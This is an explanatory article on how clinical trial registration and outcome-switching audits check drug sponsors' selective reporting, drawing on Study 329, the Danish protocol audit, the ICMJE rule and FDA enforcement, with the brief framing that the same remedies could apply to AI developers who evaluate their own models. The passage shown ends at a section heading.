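# Trial registration and outcome-switching audits as checks on sponsors, and their use in AI evaluation

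## How choosing outcomes after seeing the results misleads

Trial registration means entering a dated description of a clinical trial in a public database before the trial begins. An outcome-switching audit compares that description, or the trial's full plan, with the article the investigators publish. Both exist because drug companies often pay for the trials of their own drugs and can choose which results to show after seeing the data. AI developers now test their own models and write the reports on them, so the same remedies might constrain them too. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, which has decades of experience with the problem.

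A *sponsor* is the company or body that pays for or runs a study and has an interest in its result. The *protocol* is the full written plan of the study. An *outcome* is anything the investigators measure to compare the groups, such as a depression score, a relapse or a death. The *primary outcome* determines whether the trial succeeds or fails, and investigators usually use it to calculate how many patients they need. *Secondary outcomes* are other measurements in the protocol that do not determine whether the trial succeeds.

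A difference between two groups is *statistically significant*, at the usual 5% level, if a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty when the treatment does nothing. This 5% limit on false positives holds for a single test that the investigators chose in advance. It weakens when they can choose among tests by deciding which outcome to stress, in which week to measure it, which patients to leave out, and how to fill in missing data. Methodologists call these choices *researcher degrees of freedom*. Because each choice may be defensible, the problem is hard to see from outside.

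### The arithmetic

Suppose a drug has no effect. A single test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of giving a "significant" result. If the investigators test k independent outcomes, the probability that none is significant is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^k. That is about 23% for five outcomes and about 40% for ten.

Real outcomes are rarely independent, because they come from the same patients. A group that happens to improve on one depression scale will probably improve on another. If ten outcomes all carried the same information, they would amount to one test, and the chance of a false positive would fall back to 5%. Most trials lie between that case and full independence. The right-hand column below assumes that every pair of test results has a correlation of 0.5.

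| Outcomes tested | Chance of a false positive, independent outcomes | Same, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% |

Correlation between outcomes lowers the chance of finding at least one false positive, though less than one might hope. It also makes false positives more likely to occur together. When three or four significant results come from overlapping measures, their agreement may reflect a single chance fluctuation rather than independent corroboration.

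Half of these flukes will make the drug look worse than placebo, which doesn't help the sponsor, so with ten independent outcomes the chance of at least one fluke in the drug's favour is about 22%. But k is usually larger than the number of named outcomes, because one outcome can be defined in several ways. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 case study that analysed one randomised trial under eight definitions of a single outcome, bleeding. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio, which is 1 when the treatment makes no difference, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment made no difference, ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. The same patients' data could therefore have supported a claim of a large effect or no claim at all, depending on which definition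 was reported.

Researchers can correct for multiple testing simply by making each test stricter. With ten outcomes, a threshold of 0.5% for each brings the overall chance of a false positive back to just under 5%. But readers can apply this correction only if they know how many outcomes were tested. Looking at many outcomes is harmless, and often a good idea, as long as researchers disclose the number.

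### The forms of switching

*Outcome switching* means reporting outcomes that differ from those the investigators specified in advance. Prieto and colleagues set out a classification of the mismatches between registered and published primary outcomes, which comes down to these:

- omission, where a planned primary outcome disappears from the article;
- demotion, where a planned primary outcome reappears as a secondary one;
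- promotion, where a secondary outcome becomes the primary one;
- addition, where the article has a primary outcome that the plan never mentioned;
- a changed time point, such as a result at one hour where the plan had 24 hours.

Investigators can also change an outcome more subtly, without renaming it. They may alter its definition, use a different questionnaire, or replace an average score with the proportion of patients who pass a cut-off.

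Switching outcomes doesn't prove bad faith. A measurement can turn out to be impractical, or new evidence can discredit it halfway through a trial. Under CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, authors may therefore change outcomes, but they should declare the changes and give reasons. A switch misleads readers when the article presents the new outcome as if it had been planned from the start.

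### Study 329

The best-documented case is a trial of paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, in adolescents. Its sponsor, SmithKline Beecham, later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Between April 1994 and March 1997, twelve psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression. A computer-generated list assigned each patient to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or placebo, and neither patients nor investigators knew who was taking which.

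The protocol had two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52. One was the average fall in score, and the other was the proportion of "responders", meaning patients whose score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or lower. There were six secondary outcomes, including a clinician's overall rating and questionnaires on daily functioning and self-perception. The sponsor also specified a 4-point difference on the Hamilton scale as a benefit large enough to matter to patients.

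In 2001 Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and 21 co-authors published the results in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective in this age group.

Fourteen years later, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the sponsor's data as the original protocol required. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6 points, when the sponsor had sought 4. The difference among the three groups was not significant (p = 0.20). Two thirds of patients responded on paroxetine and 55% on placebo, a difference that was also not significant (p = 0.27). None of the planned secondary outcomes showed a significant difference.

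Keller's article based its claim of efficacy on four variables that appeared in no version of the protocol. It listed eight efficacy variables in all, and Le Noury and colleagues point out that only these four were statistically significant. They were a final Hamilton score of 8 or lower, the "depressed mood" item from the Hamilton scale, the equivalent item from a diagnostic interview, and a top rating from the clinician. Each was a different way of scoring an instrument the trial had already planned to use. The first is half of the original definition of a responder.

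Fifteen other unplanned measures showed no significant benefit from paroxetine. The sponsor's internal report on the trial compared the groups on 28 variables, and Keller's article made no correction for multiple testing. The protocol also required an overall test across the three groups before anyone compared paroxetine with placebo directly, but both the internal report and the article omitted it.

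Four of the 28 results were significant, more than the one or two we would expect by chance if the measures were independent. But the measures overlap heavily, so we can't tell from the count whether paroxetine had a small real effect or the same fluke showed up in all four results.

It also matters when the sponsor chose the four outcomes. According to the internal report, they were in an analysis plan drawn up about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received a document from the time. Unless the plan existed, the sponsor may have picked the outcomes because their results were favorable. Outsiders still cannot tell whether it did, which they could have checked in a dated public record.

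The published account of harms was also too favourable. Keller's article reported suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in five paroxetine patients, and the sponsor's internal report listed seven. The reanalysis, which also counted the weeks when patients were tapering off the drug, found eleven among 93, against two among 87 on placebo. The sponsor had filed most of these events under "emotional lability". The protocol did not specify a dictionary for classifying side effects, so the sponsor used its own without changing any planned outcome.

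Le Noury and colleagues declare that two of their team had worked for the sponsor's opponents in court. David Healy had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in paroxetine cases, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse GSK documents for a class action. This hardly affects how far to trust the reanalysis on efficacy, because its figures for the planned outcomes match those in the sponsor's own internal report, and the two sides disagree only about which figures count. The findings on harms are more open to argument. The team read the detailed records of only 93 of the 275 patients, and they accept that someone else could classify a few of the suicidal events differently.

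GSK told the team that the article reflected the investigators' honestly held views, and denied that it was false, fraudulent or misleading. Keller also stood by his conclusions, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015).

Correction has been slow. *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 for suppressing and misreporting its paediatric trials. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a wider set of civil and criminal charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped publish a misleading article.

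The journal left the paper unmarked until 30 September 2025, when it attached an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers that falls short of retraction. By then, other papers had cited it 451 times. A lawyer had sued the journal's owner and its publisher three weeks before the warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and the journal's own review was still open that April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

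### The Danish protocols

One notorious trial is little evidence of how common the practice was. Measuring that required a set of protocols that investigators had not selected for the purpose, and protocols were mostly confidential. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), got them from the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark, which had to approve every trial in their area. They compared the protocols of randomised trials that the committees had handled in 1994 and 1995 with the resulting articles. They found articles for 102 trials, which had 3,736 outcomes in total. The median trial had 27 outcomes, enough for a 75% chance of at least one false positive if they were all independent.

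The protocol or the article identified a primary outcome for 82 of the trials. The two did not match in 51 of those (62%). The articles demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials, omitted one in 20, promoted a non-primary outcome in 12, and introduced a primary outcome that was not in the protocol in 11. Some articles made several of these changes. None of them mentioned that the plan had changed. Later audits, which could use public registries, have tended to find mismatches in roughly a third of trials.

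Chan and colleagues asked all the trial investigators whether their trial had any unpublished outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said there were none, but in all 42 cases the protocol and the article showed otherwise. When the team then sent lists of the missing outcomes and asked for reasons, few replied. Those who did mostly cited a lack of statistical significance, clinical importance, or journal space. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, a similar study that started from published articles, reported the same three reasons. Many of the 42 may have forgotten, but asking authors is still a poor way to find out which outcomes they left out.

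The changes to primary outcomes may reflect sloppiness rather than bias, so the evidence is less clear than the 62% suggests. Among the 51 mismatched trials, the changes favoured significant results in 16 and non-significant ones in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the rest. Some protocols were so vague that an apparent switch may only reflect details the protocol had left out.

The pattern is much clearer across all outcomes. The odds that an article reported an outcome in full were 2.4 times as high if the outcome was significant. For harms, the odds were 4.7 times as high if the harm was significant. A ratio of 2.4 would result if articles fully reported 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. Chan and colleagues found no link between the size of this bias and who had paid for the trial. Academic investigators want publishable results too, so a remedy aimed only at companies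 would miss part of the problem.

### What a dated public plan can expose

Three different things can go wrong between a sponsor's data and the public, and a dated plan does not deal with them equally well.

A whole trial may go unpublished. Chan and colleagues found no article for 172 of the 274 randomised trials that the Danish committees had approved. Some of those 172 never began or never finished, and others presumably produced results that nobody wrote up. A reader could not have learned from the published literature alone that any of them existed. A public entry made before the first patient enrols can't supply missing results, but it shows that somebody planned a trial, so others can ask what became of it. Medical journals began requiring such entries as a condition of publication in 2005.

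The outcomes reported in a published trial may differ from the ones originally planned. A dated plan is best at exposing this problem, since anyone can compare it with the article. This works only if someone makes the comparison and the plan is specific. An entry that promised only to measure "depression" would have been compatible with everything in Keller's article, planned or not.

A sponsor may also bias a trial before it starts, by choosing a weak competitor, a convenient dose or an easy group of patients. The article then matches the plan, and an audit finds nothing. As Prieto and colleagues note, registration cannot remove a bias that is already in the design. Study 329 may be an example. Its protocol put the imipramine patients on 200 to 300 mg a day, which Le Noury and colleagues call high for adolescents; in six earlier trials that the sponsor had submitted to regulators, adults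 averaged 140 mg. About a third of the imipramine group dropped out because of side effects, which can only have made paroxetine look more tolerable by comparison. Le Noury and colleagues do not allege that this was the intention. A public protocol would have let a specialist object to the dose in 1994, but someone would still have had to notice the problem.

Comparing the names of a trial's planned and published outcomes also won't reveal changes to the data behind an outcome. In 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted its 2021 report on avacopan, a drug for a rare disease, over results for nine patients. According to the retraction notice, cited in Applied Clinical Trials (2026), those patients were reassessed on the primary outcome after the trial had ended and the blind was broken. In the first analysis, before any reassessment, the drug had missed significance on sustained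 remission, one of its main measures, according to an expert report that plaintiffs filed in a shareholder lawsuit and an FDA document cites. Amgen (2026), which now owns the drug, defends its overall record and has sponsored a new, blinded assessment of the trial's primary outcomes by the Duke Clinical Research Institute.

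## The rule that trials be registered before they start

When Chan and colleagues published their study of the confidential Danish protocols in 2004, the United States already had a public trial registry, but it held only a small share of trials and Congress had designed it for a different purpose.

ClinicalTrials.gov began as a service for patients. In 1988 Congress ordered a database of AIDS trials. In 1997 it extended this to trials of drugs for any serious or life-threatening disease and told the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to run the database. NIH opened the site on 29 February 2000. The 1997 law required each entry to give the purpose of the drug, who could enrol, where, and whom to contact, which is most of what a patient looking for a trial needs. It did not require entries to list the outcomes the trial would measure, so they could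 not be used to check for outcome switching.

At first the site held mostly trials that the NIH sponsored, and most company trials were missing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, did not finish its guidance for companies on what to submit until March 2002, and it had no power to fine sponsors for missing entries until 2007. Sponsors also had a commercial reason to withhold information, since an entry shows competitors what a company is testing. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) described a search in May 2005 which found that some companies had registered trials but entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name.

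### A condition of publication

A decision by journal editors changed sponsors' behaviour. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group whose members then included the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*. In September 2004 its eleven member journals all published the same editorial, *Clinical Trial Registration*, announcing that they would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had entered it in a public registry. Trials that started enrolling after 1 July 2005 had to be registered by the time the first patient enrolled. Trials already running had until 13 September 2005.

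The second deadline was a concession, because without it the editors would have excluded every unregistered trial already under way. But a sponsor that registered a running trial in September 2005 might already have seen some of the data, so although the entry proved that the trial existed, it was weak evidence of the original plan.

The rule covered any study that assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group to learn how the treatment affected their health. It applied to surgery, devices and behavioural therapy as well as drugs, but not to phase 1 trials, which are small early studies of toxicity and how the body handles a drug. In May 2005 the editors narrowed the rule slightly, to trials with a control group running at the same time. Two years later they widened it to include phase 1 trials and trials without a comparison group, if enrolment began on or after 1 July 2008, reasoning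 that early studies can guide later research or give warning of harm.

The editors accepted any registry that was free to read, electronically searchable, open to anyone who wanted to register, and run by a non-profit body with some way of checking that entries were valid. Each entry had to define the primary and secondary outcomes and give the hypothesis, the target number of patients, the funder and the main dates. At the time, ClinicalTrials.gov was the only registry the ICMJE knew of that qualified.

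The World Health Organization (WHO) was working on a common standard, and in 2005 the editors adopted its list of 20 items as their minimum. In their notes on the list, De Angelis and colleagues asked for the time at which investigators would measure each outcome, such as "blood pressure at 12 months". The editors also said they would treat an entry with blank or uninformative fields as inadequate. From 2007 they accepted any "primary register" in the WHO's international network, but refused its smaller "partner registers" because for-profit companies ran some of them.

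Sponsors began registering trials in large numbers almost as soon as the policy took effect. ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 one month after, a rise of 73% (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007, *Clinical trial registration*). By April 2007 it held more than 40,000. Much of the first jump must have been a backlog of trials already running. But later growth averaged more than 200 trials a week, so sponsors kept registering after the backlog had cleared.

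Others besides the editors were pressing for this. New York's attorney general had sued GSK in 2004 over its paediatric trials, and Congress was considering a bill to expand registration. But neither the lawsuit nor the bill set a deadline in September 2005, and the jump in registrations closely matches the editors' dates.

### Why sponsors complied, and where the pressure ends

The editors had no legal authority, but they controlled access to the journals that doctors read. Publication in those journals matters to companies that want doctors to prescribe their drugs and to academic investigators who want promotion. Sponsors had complained that registration would cause delay and reveal their research plans to competitors. The editors replied that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks.

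The leading journals' threat to reject unregistered trials was strong because a sponsor has to decide whether to register before it knows how the trial will turn out. If it doesn't register and the drug works, it can't go back and register on time, and those journals won't publish the trial. So a sponsor that wants to publish its successes there has to register every trial that might succeed, including those that go on to fail. Filling in 20 fields is little work to keep that option open.

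Making registration a condition of publication gives a sponsor no reason to register a trial if it never wanted the option to publish. The sponsor may be running a small exploratory study, or one meant only for a regulator, who will see the data whether or not a journal publishes them. The journal editors who set the policy wrote in 2004, "We speak only for ourselves". In 2007 the policy still bound only 12 journals, although many others had copied it.

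Editors can also make exceptions. The 2005 update let each editor decide, case by case, whether to consider an unregistered trial that aimed to explore the biology of a disease or to prepare for a larger trial. The authors had to show that they had a sound reason for not registering. This arrangement was to last two years, but editors will always have a reasonable argument for excusing an important unregistered trial. If they reject it after it has finished, its results may stay hidden, which is the harm the policy was supposed to prevent.

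The rule's biggest gap is that it doesn't make sponsors publish their results. Editors can only reject articles they receive, so a sponsor that registers a trial, dislikes the result and writes nothing has broken no journal's rule. Laine and colleagues could only suggest that people who wanted a public record might require a short abstract in the registry if results were still unpublished 24 months after data collection closed. They promised that their journals would not count such an abstract as prior publication, which removed one excuse for not reporting results.

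### What the US law adds

Congress went further in September 2007 with section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act, which requires the "responsible party" (the sponsor or lead investigator) to register certain trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and later post a summary of the results there, whether or not anyone publishes an article. A regulation in force since 18 January 2017 clarified and expanded these duties. According to an FDA letter to campaigners (FDA, 2024), registration is due within 21 days of the first enrolment, and results are generally due within a year of the *primary completion date*, when investigators collect the last measurement for the primary outcome. Sponsors can get extensions for posting results.

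| | ICMJE journals | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Registration due | At or before first enrolment | Within 21 days after first enrolment |
| Results due | No requirement | Generally within a year of primary completion |
| Phase 1 trials | Covered since July 2008 | Exempt |
| Trials affected | Those whose authors want to publish in a member journal | Those of FDA-regulated products with a link to the United States |
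| Sanction | No publication in those journals | Fines, and loss of NIH grants |

The 21-day allowance means that US law does not strictly require anyone to register before a trial starts, as *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) points out. The delay hardly matters in most trials. In a blinded eight-week trial like Study 329, for example, the sponsor could have learned almost nothing useful about efficacy in that time. It matters more in an unblinded trial that measures its outcome within hours, because the sponsor could look at the first patients' results before naming a primary outcome. A company can also obey the law by registering on day 20 and still break the editors' rule.

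The law does not require anyone to post the results of a trial that ended before 18 January 2017 if the FDA has never approved the product. Disappointing trials are one reason products never win approval, so this exemption probably hides bad results more often than good ones.

### Eight notices and no fines

The FDA enforces the rule in stages. It first sends a "pre-notice", a letter that identifies a possible violation and gives the recipient about 30 days before the agency looks at the trial again. If the agency then finds a violation, it must issue a formal *notice of noncompliance*. A recipient that still does nothing for another 30 days may be fined. UAEM (Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group) puts the maximum at $10,000 a day. A full year at that rate would be $3.65 million, which could hurt a university department but would have little effect on a large drug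 company. Decker and Ottaviani cite an estimate that each approved drug costs about $1.4 billion to develop.

The FDA sent its first formal notice to Acceleron Pharma on 27 April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law. It issued two more that summer, a fourth in April 2022, a fifth in July 2023 and a sixth in December 2024. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of notices and penalties also lists a seventh from January 2026 and an undated eighth, which the agency had issued by late April 2026. The recipients are five companies, a foundation and two doctors. None of the largest drug makers is among them, and the table lists no fines.

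Pre-notices are more common, though still rare. A freedom-of-information request found 58 from 2013 to April 2021, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Only one concerned a missing registration. Sponsors may be registering their trials, or the FDA may be missing those who don't, because it looks for violations largely in data from ClinicalTrials.gov, where an unregistered trial does not appear. The total number of pre-notices had reached 149 by March 2024, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, and 232 by April 2026, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The pace has risen from about 7 a year to about 40.

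In February 2023 UAEM petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to start imposing fines. The agency refused both requests a year later. It said that no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand, which takes time from other duties that may do more for public health. To impose a fine, the agency must also prove the violation, offer a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then go through as many as two rounds of appeal. It did agree to publish its pre-notices, and has done so since December 2023.

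The FDA also defended its approach by saying that it worked. Recipients had resolved all five notices it had issued by then, and it had found few violations in more than 430 inspections since 2017. UAEM agrees that notices usually bring compliance, but that is a reason to send more of them. The inspections are also poor evidence about sponsors in general if the FDA mostly inspects companies that are seeking its approval and so have a strong reason to keep their records in order.

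On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not cleared quality control. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, welcomed the move in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*. It had suggested a mass mailing, and its founder, Till Bruckner, expects the messages to prompt the release of hundreds of missing results. But Christopher Morten, a law professor who helped write the 2023 petition, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania said the FDA should simply start issuing fines.

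That autumn the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). These may not be formal notices, because an FDA letter to Duchesnay refers to "potential noncompliance", the agency's wording for a pre-notice.

### How many results are missing

When the FDA announced the March messages, it estimated that 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the agency did not say which years it had examined, or how many of the trials concerned drugs and how many devices. TranspariMED cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The two figures probably differ because outsiders can't see the confidential documents that settle whether the law applies to a given trial, a difficulty the FDA complains of. On either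 estimate, sponsors have posted results for 70% to 80% of the trials that require them.

The FDA does not publish a running count. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that tries to fill the gap by ranking sponsors on their record of sharing results and keeping a tally of the fines the government could have imposed.

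Many results are also posted late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that the average time to posting results was longer than the one-year limit. Some of that delay may be legal, because of extensions and exemptions. But results were late even though these drugs were approved and their sponsors therefore had the least to hide.

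People disagree about why results go missing. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of the March messages, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable findings. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write for a blog on FDA law, say that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors going out of business. TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities, where researchers gain little by writing up a treatment that failed. None of them gives figures. Whether the omission was deliberate matters less to a reader of the evidence than to a prosecutor, because forgetfulness also distorts the record if people are more likely to forget disappointing trials.

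In the European Union, sponsors apply for permission to run a drug trial through the same system that supplies the public registry, so they can't easily start first and register later. They have been less consistent about reporting results. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, recalls an academic study, which he had discussed that May, showing that half of the EU's drug trials were in breach of its new transparency law. By the autumn the European Medicines Agency, the EU's regulator, reported that fewer than 10% of trials with results due were missing them. Both figures could be right, since a late or incomplete report may break the law without counting as missing. The agency sends sponsors automatic reminders, but only national regulators can enforce the law. According to Bruckner, regulators do not appear to check whether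 sponsors' uploaded documents contain everything the law requires, and earlier research found that some lacked basic outcome data.

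## What a registry entry fixes and what it leaves open

A sponsor can meet every registration deadline and still keep most of its freedom over what it reports, because a vague entry is compatible with almost any result. How much an entry constrains the sponsor depends on what the sponsor writes in a few fields and whether readers can see the original wording.

### The twenty fields

Thirteen of the 20 items that the journal editors adopted in 2005 mostly identify the trial and the people responsible for it. They include the trial's number, two titles, the funder, the sponsors, two contacts and the status of ethics approval and recruitment. These items don't restrict the analysis, but some help readers check it. The registry, not the sponsor, sets the registration date, so anyone can compare that date with the start of enrolment.

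The other seven items describe the design. The table below follows the notes that De Angelis and colleagues attached to the list.

| Field | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The disease under study | How to measure it |
| Key eligibility criteria | Who may enter the trial | Whom the analysis later leaves out |
| Interventions | The treatment, the comparison and the duration | The dose, which the notes do not mention |
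| Study type | Randomisation, blinding, kind of control group | The statistical method |
| Target sample size | How many patients to enrol | Whether to test the data along the way |
| Primary outcome | What decides success, and when to measure it | How to score and summarise it |
| Key secondary outcomes | Further measurements and their timing | Which of them the article stresses |

The registered sample size matters because a sponsor that can stop whenever it likes could test the data after every batch of patients and end the trial on a lucky result. With a registered target, readers can at least see that the trial stopped early. The target is also a rough check on the primary outcome, since *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* tells investigators to use that outcome to calculate how many patients they need. If the article's primary outcome would have required a very different number,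 something may have changed.

However, a sponsor can register any number of primary outcomes. In *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2011) found that 20% of the 2,178 trials with results on the site reported more than two primary outcomes and 5% reported more than five. One trial had 71, which hardly commits the sponsor to anything, although readers can count the outcomes and correct for the number.

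### How specific an outcome has to be

Zarin, who worked at the US National Library of Medicine, and her co-authors divided the description of an outcome into four levels, plus a time frame. The *domain* is the general subject, such as depression. The *specific measurement* is the instrument, such as the Hamilton scale. The *specific metric* is the figure taken from each patient, such as the final score or the change since the start. The *method of aggregation* combines the patients' figures into one group result, such as a mean or the proportion of patients who improved by half.

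Suppose a trial uses three depression questionnaires and sees patients at weeks 4, 8 and 12, but its registry entry lists the outcome only as "depression at follow-up". The sponsor can then choose any questionnaire and any visit, use either the score at that visit or the change from baseline, and report the mean, the median or the proportion of patients who pass a cut-off. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 possible analyses. Each detail added to the entry reduces the number. The last column gives the chance that a useless drug yields at least one significant result, again assuming that every pair of results has a correlation of 0.5.

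| Registered primary outcome | Analyses it permits | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Depression at follow-up | 54 | 64% |
| Hamilton score at follow-up | 18 | 40% |
| Change in Hamilton score from baseline to follow-up | 9 | 27% |
| Mean change in Hamilton score from baseline to follow-up | 3 | 13% |
| Mean change in Hamilton score from baseline to week 12 | 1 | 5% |

The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the mean and the median of the same scores usually agree. But the count of 54 is too low for most real trials, because it includes only one cut-off for each measure. Every further cut-off would add 18 analyses.

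*Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a common kind of entry, the PHQ-9 (a depression questionnaire) "at weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12". This entry meets the journal editors' current requirements, yet up to 27 different results would fit it. The guidance updates the 2011 scheme by making the cut-off a separate element, and says trialists should also state whether each patient's value is a quantity or a category. Study 329 shows why the cut-off needs its own element. An entry reading "the proportion of responders on the Hamilton scale" would have fit both the protocol's definition of a responder and the narrower one in Keller's article.

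Few entries are specific enough. When Zarin and colleagues examined the first primary outcome of 100 randomly chosen trials in 2010, 36 entries gave only a domain and another 25 added only the measurement instrument. Only 13 specified how participants' results would be aggregated. Twenty-eight lacked a specific time frame.

More recent results are no better. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, found that only 12.8% of 538 outcomes registered before their trials began had a complete definition. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 13% from 2010 because it includes secondary outcomes and uses the newer definition. In rheumatology, Buitrago-Garcia, Mehouachi and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions of primary outcomes improved between 2009 and 2013 and then stopped improving. The metric was the detail most often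 missing. Nelson, Tse and colleagues, in *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, found only 3 of 135 primary outcomes unclear, but they counted an outcome as unclear only if it used a vague term such as "safety".

In the latest versions of the same entries that Ying, Ninan and colleagues examined, 74.5% of outcomes were completely defined. So sponsors supplied most of the missing details, but only after registering the trial. Many presumably did so when they posted results, since a results table needs a precise label for every row, and by then the choice of definition no longer constrained anyone.

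ClinicalTrials.gov staff review every entry before it appears. The site also instructs sponsors not to use a domain alone, such as "depression", as an outcome's title. But the registry can't require more than federal law does, and Ying, Li and colleagues point out that the law sometimes obliges registries to post entries they consider problematic.

### What only an analysis plan can settle

Even the last row of the table leaves choices open. A registry entry is a short summary in fixed fields. The protocol explains the whole trial, including its procedures and rationale, and a *statistical analysis plan* sets out the calculations in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

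A registry entry might give the outcome as the mean change in Hamilton score from baseline to week 12, which leaves the sponsor several ways to analyse it. Some patients will have dropped out by week 12, and the sponsor can analyse either only those who finished or everyone it assigned to a treatment. If it includes everyone, it has to fill in the missing scores. It might repeat each patient's last known score, assume that dropouts did not improve, or estimate their scores from those of similar patients. It can then compare the groups directly, adjust for how ill patients were at the start, or adjust for both initial illness and clinic. (Statisticians call these factors *covariates*.) That gives three analyses of the patients who finished and nine of the full group, or 12 in total for one outcome. Testing men, women, younger patients, older patients, mild cases and severe cases separately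 would add 12 more for each of the six subgroups.

These choices come up in most trials. In a sample of 684 trials with posted results, Zarin and colleagues found that only about 31% included every participant in the analysis of the first primary outcome, and 24% included 90% or fewer. In a similar sample, sponsors used an average of 2.5 different sets of patients for each treatment group, depending on the outcome, and in one case they used 25. There may be good reasons to leave patients out, but Zarin and colleagues say that judging those reasons would take a detailed review of each study, and a registry entry doesn't contain enough information for that.

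An analysis plan dated before the trial would settle most of this. ClinicalTrials.gov lets sponsors attach one, along with the protocol. But according to Ying and colleagues, many of the laws and policies on registration are 10 to 20 years old and do not require sponsors to share either document before enrolment begins. Psychologists adopted registration later than medical researchers but often went further. In some disciplines "preregistration" includes a public protocol and analysis plan, while medical "registration" may mean only filling in the registry's fields. If the plan stays private, as it did in Study 329, outsiders can't check it.

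### Late entries

Late registration, which makes an entry weak evidence of the original plan, is still common. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined a random sample of 130 randomised trials published in 2024. Investigators had registered 69 of them (53%) before the start or within 30 days of it. They had registered another 27 late, with a median delay of 632 days. Of the remaining articles, 28 didn't mention registration and two gave the registration number of a different trial.

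Nelson and colleagues found late registration in only 23 of 100 trials from the same year, but they drew their sample from articles that cited a registry number, which excludes unregistered trials. If unregistered trials are left out of the other sample too, its late share is 27 of 96, or 28%, so the two studies roughly agree.

Registering a trial late does little harm if nobody could yet have seen results on the primary outcome, but investigators often could have. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* covered 487 trials in leading American specialty journals from 2010 to 2015. About a quarter were registered late, and 68% of those were late enough for investigators to have looked at some primary outcome data first, according to a summary on a BioMed Central blog.

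*Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that reached the journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper registration. Most were registered late, by a median of 193 days. Journals eventually published 155 of the 176 trials, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. Only 24 of the 155 articles openly acknowledged the problem.

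*The BMJ* later began asking authors whether they had registered their trials on time. Of 72 authors who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, or thought that registering within the 21 days allowed by US law was enough. But only about one in ten of the late trials in the earlier group were registered less than three weeks after they started.

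Sponsors can also make a late registration look on time by changing the trial's start date. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* examined all 11,908 trials that sponsors first registered on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2015. In 235 of them (2.0%), the original start date was before the registration date, and a later edit moved it past that date. A few of these edits may correct honest mistakes. Because start dates can be edited, Blanco and colleagues took the date of first enrolment from the manuscripts rather than using the registries' start dates.

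### Two records of one trial

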